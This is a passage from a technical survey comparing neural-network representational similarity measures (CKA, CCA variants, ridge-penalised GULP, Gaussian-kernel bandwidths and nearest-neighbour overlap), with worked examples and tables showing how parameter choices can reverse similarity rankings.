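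The adjustment also changed the sign of a result for language models. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected it to change least when the new language was easy to confuse with English, as judged by a separate classifier. The rank correlation between this measure of language similarity and CKA was −0.36, the opposite of what they expected, but it was 0.92 with adjusted CKA. Repeating the fine-tuning ten times makes the results more stable, but the experiment included only four languages. The adjustment made almost no difference when predicting which networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

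Plain CKA and adjusted CKA measure different things. Two early layers that both preserve pixel similarity have similar geometry, and plain CKA measures this correctly. Adjusted CKA measures the similarity that remains beyond what the layers share through the inputs, so it is more useful for studying what training has added. It is also less stable when both networks follow the inputs closely, because its denominator then approaches zero.

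### Is the sensitivity to large directions intended?

One defense of CKA is that high-variance directions should count for more, as Kornblith and colleagues argued from the way gradient descent learns. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) offers another by showing that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree on average over many possible tasks. A readout can use a strong signal more easily than a weak one, so under this interpretation CKA is right to weight directions by variance.

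Some empirical results support this. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) finds that linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which reflect the overall shape of a representation, are among the best measures for separating trained from untrained networks. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations in which CKA ranked the network that had generated the data above all other candidates. However, the simulated data contained no noise, and CKA did not separate convolutional networks from transformers well when the generating network was not among the candidates.

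The reply works for the average over many tasks, but researchers usually care about one task or a few. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a part of the representation that is irrelevant to the task can completely dominate raw RSA, so that two functionally equivalent networks appear to have arbitrarily different geometry. The blue and white backgrounds are a real case of a large direction that differed between networks and that training could suppress without loss. (The converse problem, that CKA may miss the loss of small but useful directions, depends on how a measure treats low-variance components.)

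*Contravariance Theory* also proves that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a good match after rotation and rescaling, but this match is again weighted by variance, so it may mostly concern a few inputs. A low score is harder to interpret, because one large response that the two representations don't share can hide their agreement on everything else. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest responses can show how much the score depends on them. If the score barely changes, the usual defense of CKA applies. If it changes a lot, the original score mainly described those inputs.

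## Variance cut-offs and ridge penalties: from CCA to CKA

CCA in effect whitens each representation, rescaling all directions to the same variance, whereas CKA gives high-variance directions more weight. Because of this whitening, as Kornblith and colleagues proved, CCA gives all full-rank representations the same similarity score once the number of units p reaches the number of inputs n. Centering lowers the maximum rank by one, so with centered data this already happens at p = n − 1.

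For unrelated representations with p₁ and p₂ units, the mean squared canonical correlation over n inputs averages max(p₁, p₂)/(n − 1), so it rises gradually as n falls. Two unrelated layers of 512 units score on average about 0.05 with 10,000 inputs, 0.5 with 1,025 and 1 with 513.

Using more inputs solves this problem, but with equal weights, two networks that match only in their small principal components still get the same CCA score as two that match only in their large ones.

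A broader invariance makes layers even harder to tell apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) starts from a strict definition in which two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Any invertible map, even a nonlinear one, preserves that information. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information as a similarity measure because it is the same for every pair of layers in a network whose layers are all invertible.

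### Dropping or down-weighting small components

SVCCA's variance cut-off restores some ability to tell wide layers apart, because the number of retained principal components is usually well below n.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Ari Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps all the components but averages the canonical correlations unequally:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\big|\langle Xw_i,\;x_{\cdot j}\rangle\big|.$$

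The weight αᵢ is large if the i-th canonical pattern Xwᵢ accounts for much of the activity of X's units. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring the inner products and the correlations turns this formula into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y can change the score. PWCCA is also uninformative for layers with as many units as inputs, because all the correlations are then 1, and so is any weighted average of them.

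Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures in 2019 on ten small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using activations from four points within each sublayer.

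| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct sublayer, transformers (range over four read-out points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
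| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

With nine candidate layers in the convolutional networks, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, and SVCCA with the 99% cut-off did hardly better. Kornblith and colleagues also tried other cut-offs, but none revealed the layer structure.

The results were different for the transformers, where every measure did far better than chance and plain CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four read-out points. Truncation, which had helped CCA slightly in the convolutional networks, made it worse at all four.

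Layer width may explain much of the contrast between the convolutional networks and the transformers. The first convolutional layers have 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 units if each position counts separately. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the CCA score between one of these layers and an unrelated, narrower layer would be about 0.33, which could easily exceed the score of the true match. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 inputs (one per token). The 2019 result is therefore strong evidence against CCA for wide layers of unequal size, but much weaker evidence against it in other cases.

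One result of the transformer test does support weighting by variance. Each sublayer contains a step that multiplies every unit by its own learned factor. CCA is unaffected by this scaling, so its accuracy was the same before and after the step. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, which suggests that the factors are similar across training runs and help to identify the layer.

### A penalty in place of a cut-off

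A cut-off gives each direction a weight of either 1 or 0. A ridge penalty lowers the weight smoothly. Hrishikesh Vinod introduced the method in 1976 as the canonical ridge. It changes the quantity that CCA maximizes to

$$\frac{(Xw)^\top(Yv)}{\sqrt{\lVert Xw\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert Yv\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert v\rVert^2}}.$$

With κ = 0 this is the ordinary correlation. With κ above zero, long weight vectors are costly. To get an output of length 1 from a direction with eigenvalue λ, the squared length of w has to be 1/λ. The first factor under the root then grows from 1 to 1 + κ/λ, and its inverse is

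$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa/\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa}.$$

This is the direction's weight. It is close to 1 when λ is much larger than κ, 1/2 when λ = κ, and close to 0 when λ is much smaller than κ.

To turn this into a similarity score, replace each eigenvalue of the two centered Gram matrices by its weight and compute linear CKA as usual. With gᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) for X, hₐ = μₐ/(μₐ + κ) for Y, and M_ia for the squared overlap between eigenvectors i and a,

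$$S_\kappa=\frac{\sum_{i,a}g_i\,h_a\,M_{ia}}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_a h_a^2}}.$$

At κ = 0, all weights are 1. S₀ is then the mean squared canonical correlation if the widths are equal, and otherwise differs from it only by a factor that depends on the two widths. When κ is much larger than every eigenvalue, gᵢ is close to λᵢ/κ. The factor 1/κ cancels between numerator and denominator, which leaves linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues derive both limits. They also show that setting the penalty to zero for one representation and making it very large for the other gives linear regression, with a slightly different denominator.

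The penalty also changes how much unrelated data inflate the score. The average over shuffled inputs is still √(d_X d_Y)/(n − 1), but d_X and d_Y are now the participation ratios of the reweighted eigenvalues. For two layers that each have 500 units and a raw participation ratio of 20, compared on 1,001 inputs, the shuffled average falls from 0.5 at κ = 0 to 0.02 at very large κ. A score may therefore drop as κ increases simply because this bias shrinks.

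### A reversal

Suppose representations A, B and C each have four directions, with eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1. B shares only A's large direction, and C shares only A's three small ones. The other directions in B and C are unrelated to anything in A.

The weights are 100/(100 + κ) for the large direction and 1/(1 + κ) for each small one. Writing g_L and g_S for them, the scores are

$$S_\kappa(A,B)=\frac{g_L^2}{g_L^2+3g_S^2},\qquad S_\kappa(A,C)=\frac{3g_S^2}{g_L^2+3g_S^2}.$$

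| Penalty κ | A and B (large direction shared) | A and C (small directions shared) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| very large (linear CKA) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The two scores are equal when g_L = √3 g_S, which gives κ ≈ 0.74. C is more similar to A below that value, and B is more similar above it. This change in ranking is not due to sampling error, so more inputs would not remove it. B shares with A the signal that carries nearly all the variance, while C shares three of the four dimensions.

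In general, the boundary does not fall at a fixed penalty. With 100 small directions instead of three, the order would flip at κ = 10.

A variance cut-off produces the same reversal more abruptly. The large direction explains 97.1% of A's variance, so with a 95% cut-off SVCCA keeps only that direction. B then scores 1 and C scores 0. If SVCCA keeps all four directions, B scores 0.25 and C scores 0.75. The default cut-off of 99% keeps the large direction and two of the three small ones, but the small ones explain equal variance, so the choice of which two to keep is arbitrary. In that case B scores 0.33, and C can score anything from 0.33 to 0.67.

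### Penalties that look alike but differ

The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, so the flip in the example moves from κ = 0.74 to κ = 74. Adding inputs also increases the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so a fixed κ has less effect. Dividing κ by the sum of the eigenvalues corrects for this. The flip is then at 0.74/103, or about 0.007, whatever the units of measurement.

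The shape metrics of Williams and colleagues interpolate differently. They whiten the data partially,

$$X_\alpha=HX\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top HX)^{-1/2}\big),$$

which changes each singular value s of the centered data (the square root of an eigenvalue) into αs + 1 − α. They then rotate one representation to fit the other and take the angle between them. At α = 0 all singular values become 1, and the angle is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. Many researchers had used one minus that mean as a distance, but it can violate the triangle inequality, and the arccosine does not. At α = 1 the result is the Procrustes angle rather than CKA. The example shows the difference: A and B have a cosine of 0.97 at α = 1, compared with a CKA of 0.9997, because Procrustes weights shared directions by their variance and CKA by its square.

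Harvey and colleagues describe a different interpolation that also uses α, and attribute it to the earlier paper. It replaces the covariance matrix C in CCA with (1 − α)C + αI. This is the ridge family with κ = α/(1 − α), and it does end at linear CKA. If the eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1 enter both formulas directly, the order of B and C flips at α = 0.08 in the first version and at α = 0.43 in the second. At α = 0.2, the two formulas would therefore rank B and C in opposite orders.

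Williams and colleagues advise setting α above zero in most cases, because covariance matrices in practice are often singular or nearly so. In their tests on convolutional networks, distances that were invariant to more transformations needed more inputs to converge, and the fully whitened distance (α = 0) needed more than the version with α = 0.5. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) still uses α = 0, because the extra invariance makes layers of different shapes and types easier to compare. It first maps each layer to a fixed number of dimensions, and this number regularizes the distance in place of a penalty.

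### GULP: the penalty as part of a prediction task

Kornblith and colleagues had mentioned the ridge family only to set it aside, partly because they saw no clear meaning in κ. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, supply one. (The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing".) They imagine someone who uses each representation to predict a numerical target by ridge regression, which penalizes large regression weights. Two representations are close if the two sets of predictions are close for every target. After scaling each representation to a total variance of 1, the squared distance is

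$$\mathrm{GULP}_\kappa^2=\sum_i g_i^2+\sum_a h_a^2-2\sum_{i,a}g_i\,h_a\,M_{ia}.$$

GULP combines the same three sums as S_κ into a distance instead of a cosine. For any κ above zero, it satisfies the triangle inequality and is zero only if a rotation relates the two scaled representations. At κ = 0, it is zero if any invertible linear map relates them.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest gap between the two representations' predictions over all targets of limited size, but their formula gives a larger number. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated one-unit representations with variance 1, and κ = 0. For a target ax + by, the predictions are ax and by, and the mean squared gap is a² + b². This is at most 1 for a target with mean square 1, whereas the formula gives 2. The formula adds up the squared gaps over a complete set of uncorrelated targets, so it is an upper bound on the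 worst case, and the guarantee about predictions still holds.

Harvey and colleagues correctly describe the same formula as an average over random targets. Their interpretation of CKA in terms of linear readouts covers CCA as well. They choose the readout weights w that best match a target, subject to the cost

$$\frac{a}{n}\lVert Xw\rVert^2+b\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes strong output, which would use energy in a brain. The second penalizes large weights, which would require strong synapses. Setting b = 0 gives CCA, setting a = 0 gives linear CKA, and using both terms gives the ridge family, where b/a corresponds to κ.

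The average assumes that target values for different inputs are uncorrelated, but in most real tasks two nearly identical photographs have related targets. The penalty matters only because the measure averages over unspecified tasks. If the task depends only on A's large direction, B supports the same readout as A and C supports none, whatever the penalty.

### What changes with the penalty in practice

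Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed GULP for penalties ranging from one millionth of the total variance to the total variance itself. The smallest and largest penalties led to quite different descriptions of the same networks.

- *Width and depth.* They trained 400 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 100 to 1,000 units. At a relative penalty of 10⁻⁶, the distances mostly reflected the rank of the representation matrix, and wide, shallow networks were farthest from one another. At 10⁻² the networks grouped by depth, and among networks of equal depth the widest were the most alike. At 1 the picture closely resembled that of CKA.
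- *Convergence during training.* Sixteen copies of ResNet18 learned CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. With a large penalty, the average distance between them fell smoothly over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With a small one, differences stood out around the middle of training.
- *Layers of language models.* In ten copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, the first layers were close across copies at small penalties while the later ones were far apart. At large penalties the later layers also grouped together.

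The BERT result is a reversal because κ determines whether an effect appears at all. A researcher asking whether separately trained language models develop the same late layers could answer no with a small κ and yes with a large one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because each penalty shows the networks at a different resolution.

They also tested whether GULP predicts how much the results of ridge regression differ between networks. For 37 image classifiers, they assigned random targets to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to each network's last hidden layer and compared the predictions on new images. For every regression penalty, the GULP distance with the same penalty tracked the differences in predictions best. This is reassuring about the estimates but unsurprising, since the GULP formula averages over such random targets.

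A harder test was to predict a person's age from a photograph. At relative penalties of 10⁻⁶ and 1, GULP with the matching penalty was again far ahead of CCA, CKA and Procrustes. At 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², GULP's best penalty setting (10⁻²) only equalled CKA and Procrustes. GULP had no advantage when the task was classification with logistic regression instead of predicting a number, so its interpretation of κ is tied to one kind of readout.

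Smaller penalties also require more data. The theoretical bound on the estimation error of squared GULP grows as 1/(κ³√n), so dividing κ by 10 could require a million times as many inputs for the same guarantee. Actual errors seem much smaller. With 2,000 or more images, two independent estimates differed on average by less than 2% of their sum. But this comparison is a poor test for bias, which affects both estimates in the same way.

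### Removing components until a measure reacts

Low-variance components may be noise, or they may hold information that a task needs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units. They deleted principal components, starting with those of lowest variance, and measured the distance between the reduced and the original representation. Each measure's threshold was its distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews.

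| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passes the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not show a change larger than the difference between seeds until only about 23 components remained, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

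Deleting low-variance components lowers CKA the least, the Procrustes cosine more, and the ridge score at κ = 0 the most. If only the k largest of p components remain, CKA with the original is the square root of their share of the summed squared eigenvalues, the Procrustes cosine is the square root of their share of the summed eigenvalues, and the ridge score is √(k/p). Suppose 23 equal components hold 80% of the variance and 745 equal small ones hold the rest. Deleting the small ones leaves a CKA of 0.999, a Procrustes cosine of 0.89 and a ridge score of 0.17. Harvey and colleagues prove a general version of the contrast between CKA and Procrustes: a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average gap between readouts, but a small gap is compatible with a large Procrustes distance if the difference is spread over many directions.

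Sensitivity to small components also has a drawback, however. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT copy was farther from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. With CKA, layer 7 of the other copy could be distinguished from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy. Random starting weights apparently affect the small components a great deal, and PWCCA counts these differences more heavily than CKA does.

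The threshold is also specific to each measure. A measure can pass it only after many deletions either because the measure changes little with each deletion or because the distances it gives between different seeds are large. Ding and colleagues therefore added a test without thresholds. From a set of representations, they picked the one with the highest accuracy on some task, then computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from that one and how far its accuracy fell below the highest.

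| What varies, and the task | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed; matching answers to questions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Layer and seed; film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed; film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

CKA ranked first when depth was the main source of variation, and last when the differences lay in small components. HANS is a test made of misleading sentence pairs, on which models do badly if they rely on the words the two sentences share. Fine-tuned copies of BERT that did equally well on ordinary data differed widely on HANS. In the last layer, CKA's correlation with these differences was only 0.19, compared with 0.57 for PWCCA. None of the measures did well on two other tests of unusual inputs.

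Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes because it never scored far below the best measure. Their evidence covers a few tasks and mainly one family of language models. They could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers because there were fewer inputs than units.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated the language tests with GULP and found the same trade-off within a single measure. Large penalties did best when layer and seed varied, and small penalties did better on HANS.

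### Choosing the penalty

Cross-validation is the standard way to choose a ridge penalty, κ. One fits the canonical directions on some of the inputs, measures their correlation on the rest, and keeps the κ with the highest correlation. Researchers who use ridge regression to predict brain recordings from networks often do this. Kornblith and colleagues objected to using cross-validation for similarity scores because it takes a lot of computation and the resulting score depends on the sample size. More fundamentally, a well-chosen penalty improves the mapping between two representations, but the aim here is to measure their similarity, and tuning makes the meaning of "similar" less clear.

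In the example, suppose cross-validation selected κ = 0.5 for A and B, and κ = 1 for A and C. Both pairs would score 0.43. With κ = 0.5 for both pairs, A and C would score higher, 0.57 to 0.43, and with κ = 1, A and B would score higher by the same margin. Tuning κ separately for each pair can mislead because it compares scores from different measures. Using a single κ for all pairs avoids this, though the choice will still depend on the number of inputs.

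A downstream task gives a better reason for choosing a particular value. In reply to the objection, Boix-Adserà and colleagues argue that if the representations will serve as inputs to a ridge regression, the penalty of that regression is the natural choice. This does not help a researcher who has no such regression in mind, and the results with logistic regression show that the choice may not carry over to other tasks. If the task is fully known, a general similarity score may not be necessary, because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, one can compare the best readouts for that target.

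Without a task, a sweep over κ is the most informative option, and it takes little compute because one eigendecomposition of each Gram matrix serves for every penalty. If one pair of networks scores higher at every κ, the choice of κ does not affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the researcher can use the crossing point to identify which eigenvalues are responsible, then delete those components and repeat a probe to see whether they matter for behavior. The sweep should use the relative scale for κ and include the shuffled average at each value, because the bias is largest at the CCA end. Its range should be fixed in advance so that a researcher cannot pick the one penalty at which the preferred network scores highest.

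## Kernel bandwidth and neighbourhood size: local and global similarity

While the ridge penalty κ controls how much each direction counts, the bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel and the neighbourhood size k control how much each pair of inputs counts, based on the distance between their responses.

In Gaussian (RBF) CKA, two responses at a distance d have a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical responses and falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so all pairs more than about three bandwidths apart look equally unrelated. If σ is 0.2 times the median distance between inputs, a pair at the median distance has a similarity of 0.000004. The same pair has a similarity of 0.04 if σ is 0.4 times the median, and 0.46 if σ is 0.8 times the median.

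### Very small and very large bandwidths

As σ approaches zero, every input becomes similar only to itself, and both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix. Plug-in CKA then approaches 1 for any two representations, as long as no two inputs have the same response. Debiased CKA ignores the diagonal, so it depends almost entirely on the closest pair of inputs, whose similarity is much larger than any other pair's. The score approaches 1 if both systems have the same closest pair and is roughly 0 if they don't.

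At the other extreme, Gaussian CKA becomes linear CKA. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves this with the approximation exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u for small u. When σ is large, each kernel entry is about 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ². Centering removes the constant 1, and double-centering the squared distances gives −2 times the centered linear Gram matrix, the same identity that links RSA to CKA. The result is

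$$HKH\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,HXX^\top H,$$

and the factor 1/σ² cancels in the CKA ratio.

The proof depends on centering. For example, two inputs could have responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one system and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the other. Their uncentered linear alignment is 0.80. Each system has only one pairwise distance, which is also its median, so uncentered Gaussian alignment is 1 at every bandwidth when σ is set relative to the median.

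When the bandwidth σ is measured in units of the median distance between inputs, the gap between Gaussian and linear CKA shrinks as 1/σ². The gap is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², where the eccentricity ρ is the largest distance between inputs divided by the median distance. Alvarez tested this on small neural networks trained on 12 tabular datasets, comparing two hidden layers of each network. Once σ exceeded ρ, the average relative difference was below about 1%. Alvarez therefore recommends choosing σ below ρ if the aim is to capture nonlinear structure.

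That upper limit is generous, since the average difference in the networks with two hidden layers was already under 10% at σ = 1, while ρ ranged from about 2 to 25. Differences above 20% appeared for several classification datasets at σ = 0.25 or less, and for one of them the difference exceeded 70% in wide networks. For most of the regression datasets, the difference stayed small at every bandwidth. The eccentricity also depends on the single largest distance, so a few outliers can inflate it. In one dataset, eight unusual examples out of 2,001 raised ρ from about 15 to 25 as the networks got wider.

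Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, traces the limit to the kernel's geometry. For large σ, the distances implied by a Gaussian kernel become proportional to Euclidean distances, so other methods that depend on those distances should become linear too. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) shows that the limit of kernel CCA also depends on its ridge penalty. As σ grows with a fixed penalty, kernel CCA approaches partial least squares, which maximizes covariance instead of correlation. It approaches linear CCA only if the penalty shrinks faster than 1/σ². The paper concludes that a kernel correlation is informative only when compared with the value for unrelated data at the same bandwidth and penalty.

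### Why σ follows the median distance

Suppose a researcher sets σ = 1 for two layers whose median distances are 0.1 and 10. In the first layer, σ is ten times the median distance, so the kernel is nearly linear. In the second, σ is a tenth of the median distance, so the kernel matrix is nearly the identity. The score would then compare the broad layout of the first layer with a matrix that contains almost no information about the layout of the second. Setting σ to the same fraction of each layer's median distance avoids this.

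The "median heuristic" can still mean different things. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) sets one bandwidth for both modalities from the distances in both, which works well only if the two sets of distances are on similar scales. The kernel formula also varies. Williams writes it as exp(−d²/ℓ), where d is the distance. Setting ℓ to the squared median distance is equivalent to setting σ to 0.71 times the median in exp(−d²/(2σ²)). Papers should therefore give the formula along with the bandwidth value.

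Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that Gaussian and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments. In their layer-matching test, this held for convolutional networks except at the smallest bandwidth, but it did not hold for transformers. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly, with σ as a fraction of the median distance. The last four columns correspond to the points within each transformer sublayer where they recorded activations.

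| Measure | Convolutional networks | After layer normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |

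Whether CKA or CCA works better on the transformers depends on σ. CCA works better than CKA at all four read-out points when σ = 0.2, at three when σ = 0.8 or CKA is linear, and at only one when σ = 0.4. The best bandwidth also varies between read-out points, so these results don't establish 0.4 as a general default.

### The chance level of neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common. It replaces the Gaussian kernel's gradual decline with a cut-off.

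Its chance level is easy to derive. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours. If the systems are unrelated, any one of the k neighbours in X is also among the k neighbours in Y with probability k/(n − 1). The expected number of shared neighbours is therefore k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives

$$\mathbb E[m_k]=\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With k = 10, this is 10/1,023 (0.0098) for 1,024 inputs and 10/9,999 (0.0010) for 10,000. It does not depend on the number of units, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* counts this as an advantage over plug-in CKA, because a researcher can hold k constant across models but usually can't do the same with their width.

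The choice of similarity matters more when k is small. With a raw dot product, one response vector with a very large norm can become a nearest neighbour of a large share of the other inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that such an outlier can bring the score close to zero, while the version with Euclidean distance stays near 1. A single outlier takes only one place in each neighbour list, so it can remove at most about 1/k of the score, which is a tenth when k = 10 but the whole score when k = 1. Scaling every response to unit length first removes the advantage of large norms.

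Huh and colleagues also used a hybrid measure that computes kernel alignment only over neighbouring inputs. *CHORD* (2026) explains that this measure becomes ordinary CKA when the number of neighbours, k, approaches the number of inputs, n, and closely resembles neighbour overlap when k is small. Plain neighbour overlap instead reaches 1 when k = n − 1, because both neighbour lists then contain every other input.

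### A ranking that flips with σ, k and n

Suppose 1,000 photographs show 500 objects, two photographs per object, and the objects fall into ten equal categories. In representation A, the two photographs of an object are 0.2 apart, other photographs from the same category are 0.6 apart, and photographs from different categories are 1 apart, so the median distance is 1. Representation B has the same categories as A, but the photographs within each category are paired at random. Representation C has the same pairs as A, but the pairs are assigned to categories at random.

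With σ = 0.2, debiased CKA is 0.07 between A and B and 0.97 between A and C. With σ = 0.4, the scores are 0.96 and 0.09. The narrow kernel responds mainly to the pairs and the wider one mainly to the categories. (Plug-in CKA would give A and B 0.74 at σ = 0.2, because the diagonal dominates.)

Neighbour overlap shows the same reversal. The table assumes that, apart from the paired photograph, the order of neighbours within a category is unrelated across the representations.

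| Inputs n | Neighbours k | A and B (same categories) | A and C (same pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 photographs, C is more similar to A than B is at k = 10, but B is more similar at k = 11 and at k = 20. If the collection grows to 10,000 photographs with the same ten categories and k stays at 20, C becomes more similar. Twenty neighbours are then a fiftieth of a category instead of a fifth, so the score depends less on the categories and more on the pairs. Raising k to 200 makes B more similar again.

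If a Gaussian kernel's σ is a fixed fraction of the median distance, adding inputs from the same source roughly preserves which distances count as close and mainly makes the estimate more precise. Keeping the number of neighbours k fixed instead shrinks the neighbourhood as inputs are added. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* uses k = 5 to keep its measure local, but whether five neighbours are local depends on the number of inputs, n.

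### From a thousand inputs to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect in the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They used the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images from Huh and colleagues' study as queries and searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections. As the collection grew from 1,024 images to a million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model. Many of the neighbours found in the small collection were selected only because it contained nothing closer.

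With k = 10, the overlap between the two models was 0.135 in the small collection and 0.008 among 15 million images and captions. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was set to 1% of n, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The overlap between models of the same modality also stayed stable, so a larger n does not automatically lower the score. Stronger language models tended to match DINOv2 better, but this trend weakened considerably when the collection grew to a million.

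Koepke and colleagues conclude that k = 10 with 1,024 inputs captures only coarse structure, although *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats results from the same setting as evidence of local agreement. A simple calculation supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. If two models sorted the inputs into the same 14 equal groups, but their neighbour rankings within each group were unrelated, the overlap would be 14k/n. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 0.137, almost exactly the observed score. If k is set to 1% of n, the overlap is 0.14 for any n.

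But this model predicts an overlap of only 0.00001 for k = 10 among 15 million inputs, and the observed 0.008 is hundreds of times higher. The two models therefore seem to agree on much finer distinctions than 14 broad groups, even though most of their closest neighbours differ. The overlap rises from about 14 times the chance level in the small collection to about 12,000 times in the largest. (The paper gives a factor of about 800, which would fit a million inputs instead of 15 million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a large multiple of a tiny chance level is not convergence. That is right, but it is compatible with partial agreement on fine detail. The largest collection also comes from a different source than the smaller ones, so its size may not explain the whole change.

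### Do similarities carry over between datasets?

Before comparing datasets, Ciernik and colleagues tested how many images CKA needs to give stable scores at different bandwidths. They took 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, computed CKA between all pairs of models and checked how much the scores changed from one sample size to the next. Most versions of CKA were stable at 10,000 images, but CKA with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000. For six of the models, they also drew 500 random subsets of each size. Even with 30,000 images, scores at σ = 0.2 varied slightly more across subsets than linear CKA scores did with 10,000.

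A narrow kernel needs more inputs because few pairs are close enough to contribute. With one image per class, an image of a dog breed has no other image of that breed nearby, so there is little fine structure to measure. In plug-in CKA, the diagonal of the kernel matrices also raises the scores most when σ and n are both small.

In their main analysis, Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. They then correlated the scores between datasets to see whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The paper describes the order of the pairs as largely consistent, yet concludes that similarities rarely transfer. Both statements are defensible because the scores changed considerably between datasets, while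 their order changed less. A correlation of 0.756 still leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. Consistency was especially low for medical images and photographs of aircraft.

The training objective mattered most for consistency. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best. This remained the main pattern at σ = 0.2, but two comparisons changed:

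- With linear CKA, supervised models were the least consistent group. With σ = 0.2, similarities among them carried over better than similarities among models trained on images with text.
- With linear CKA, models trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, were more consistent with one another than models trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. With σ = 0.2 the order flipped.

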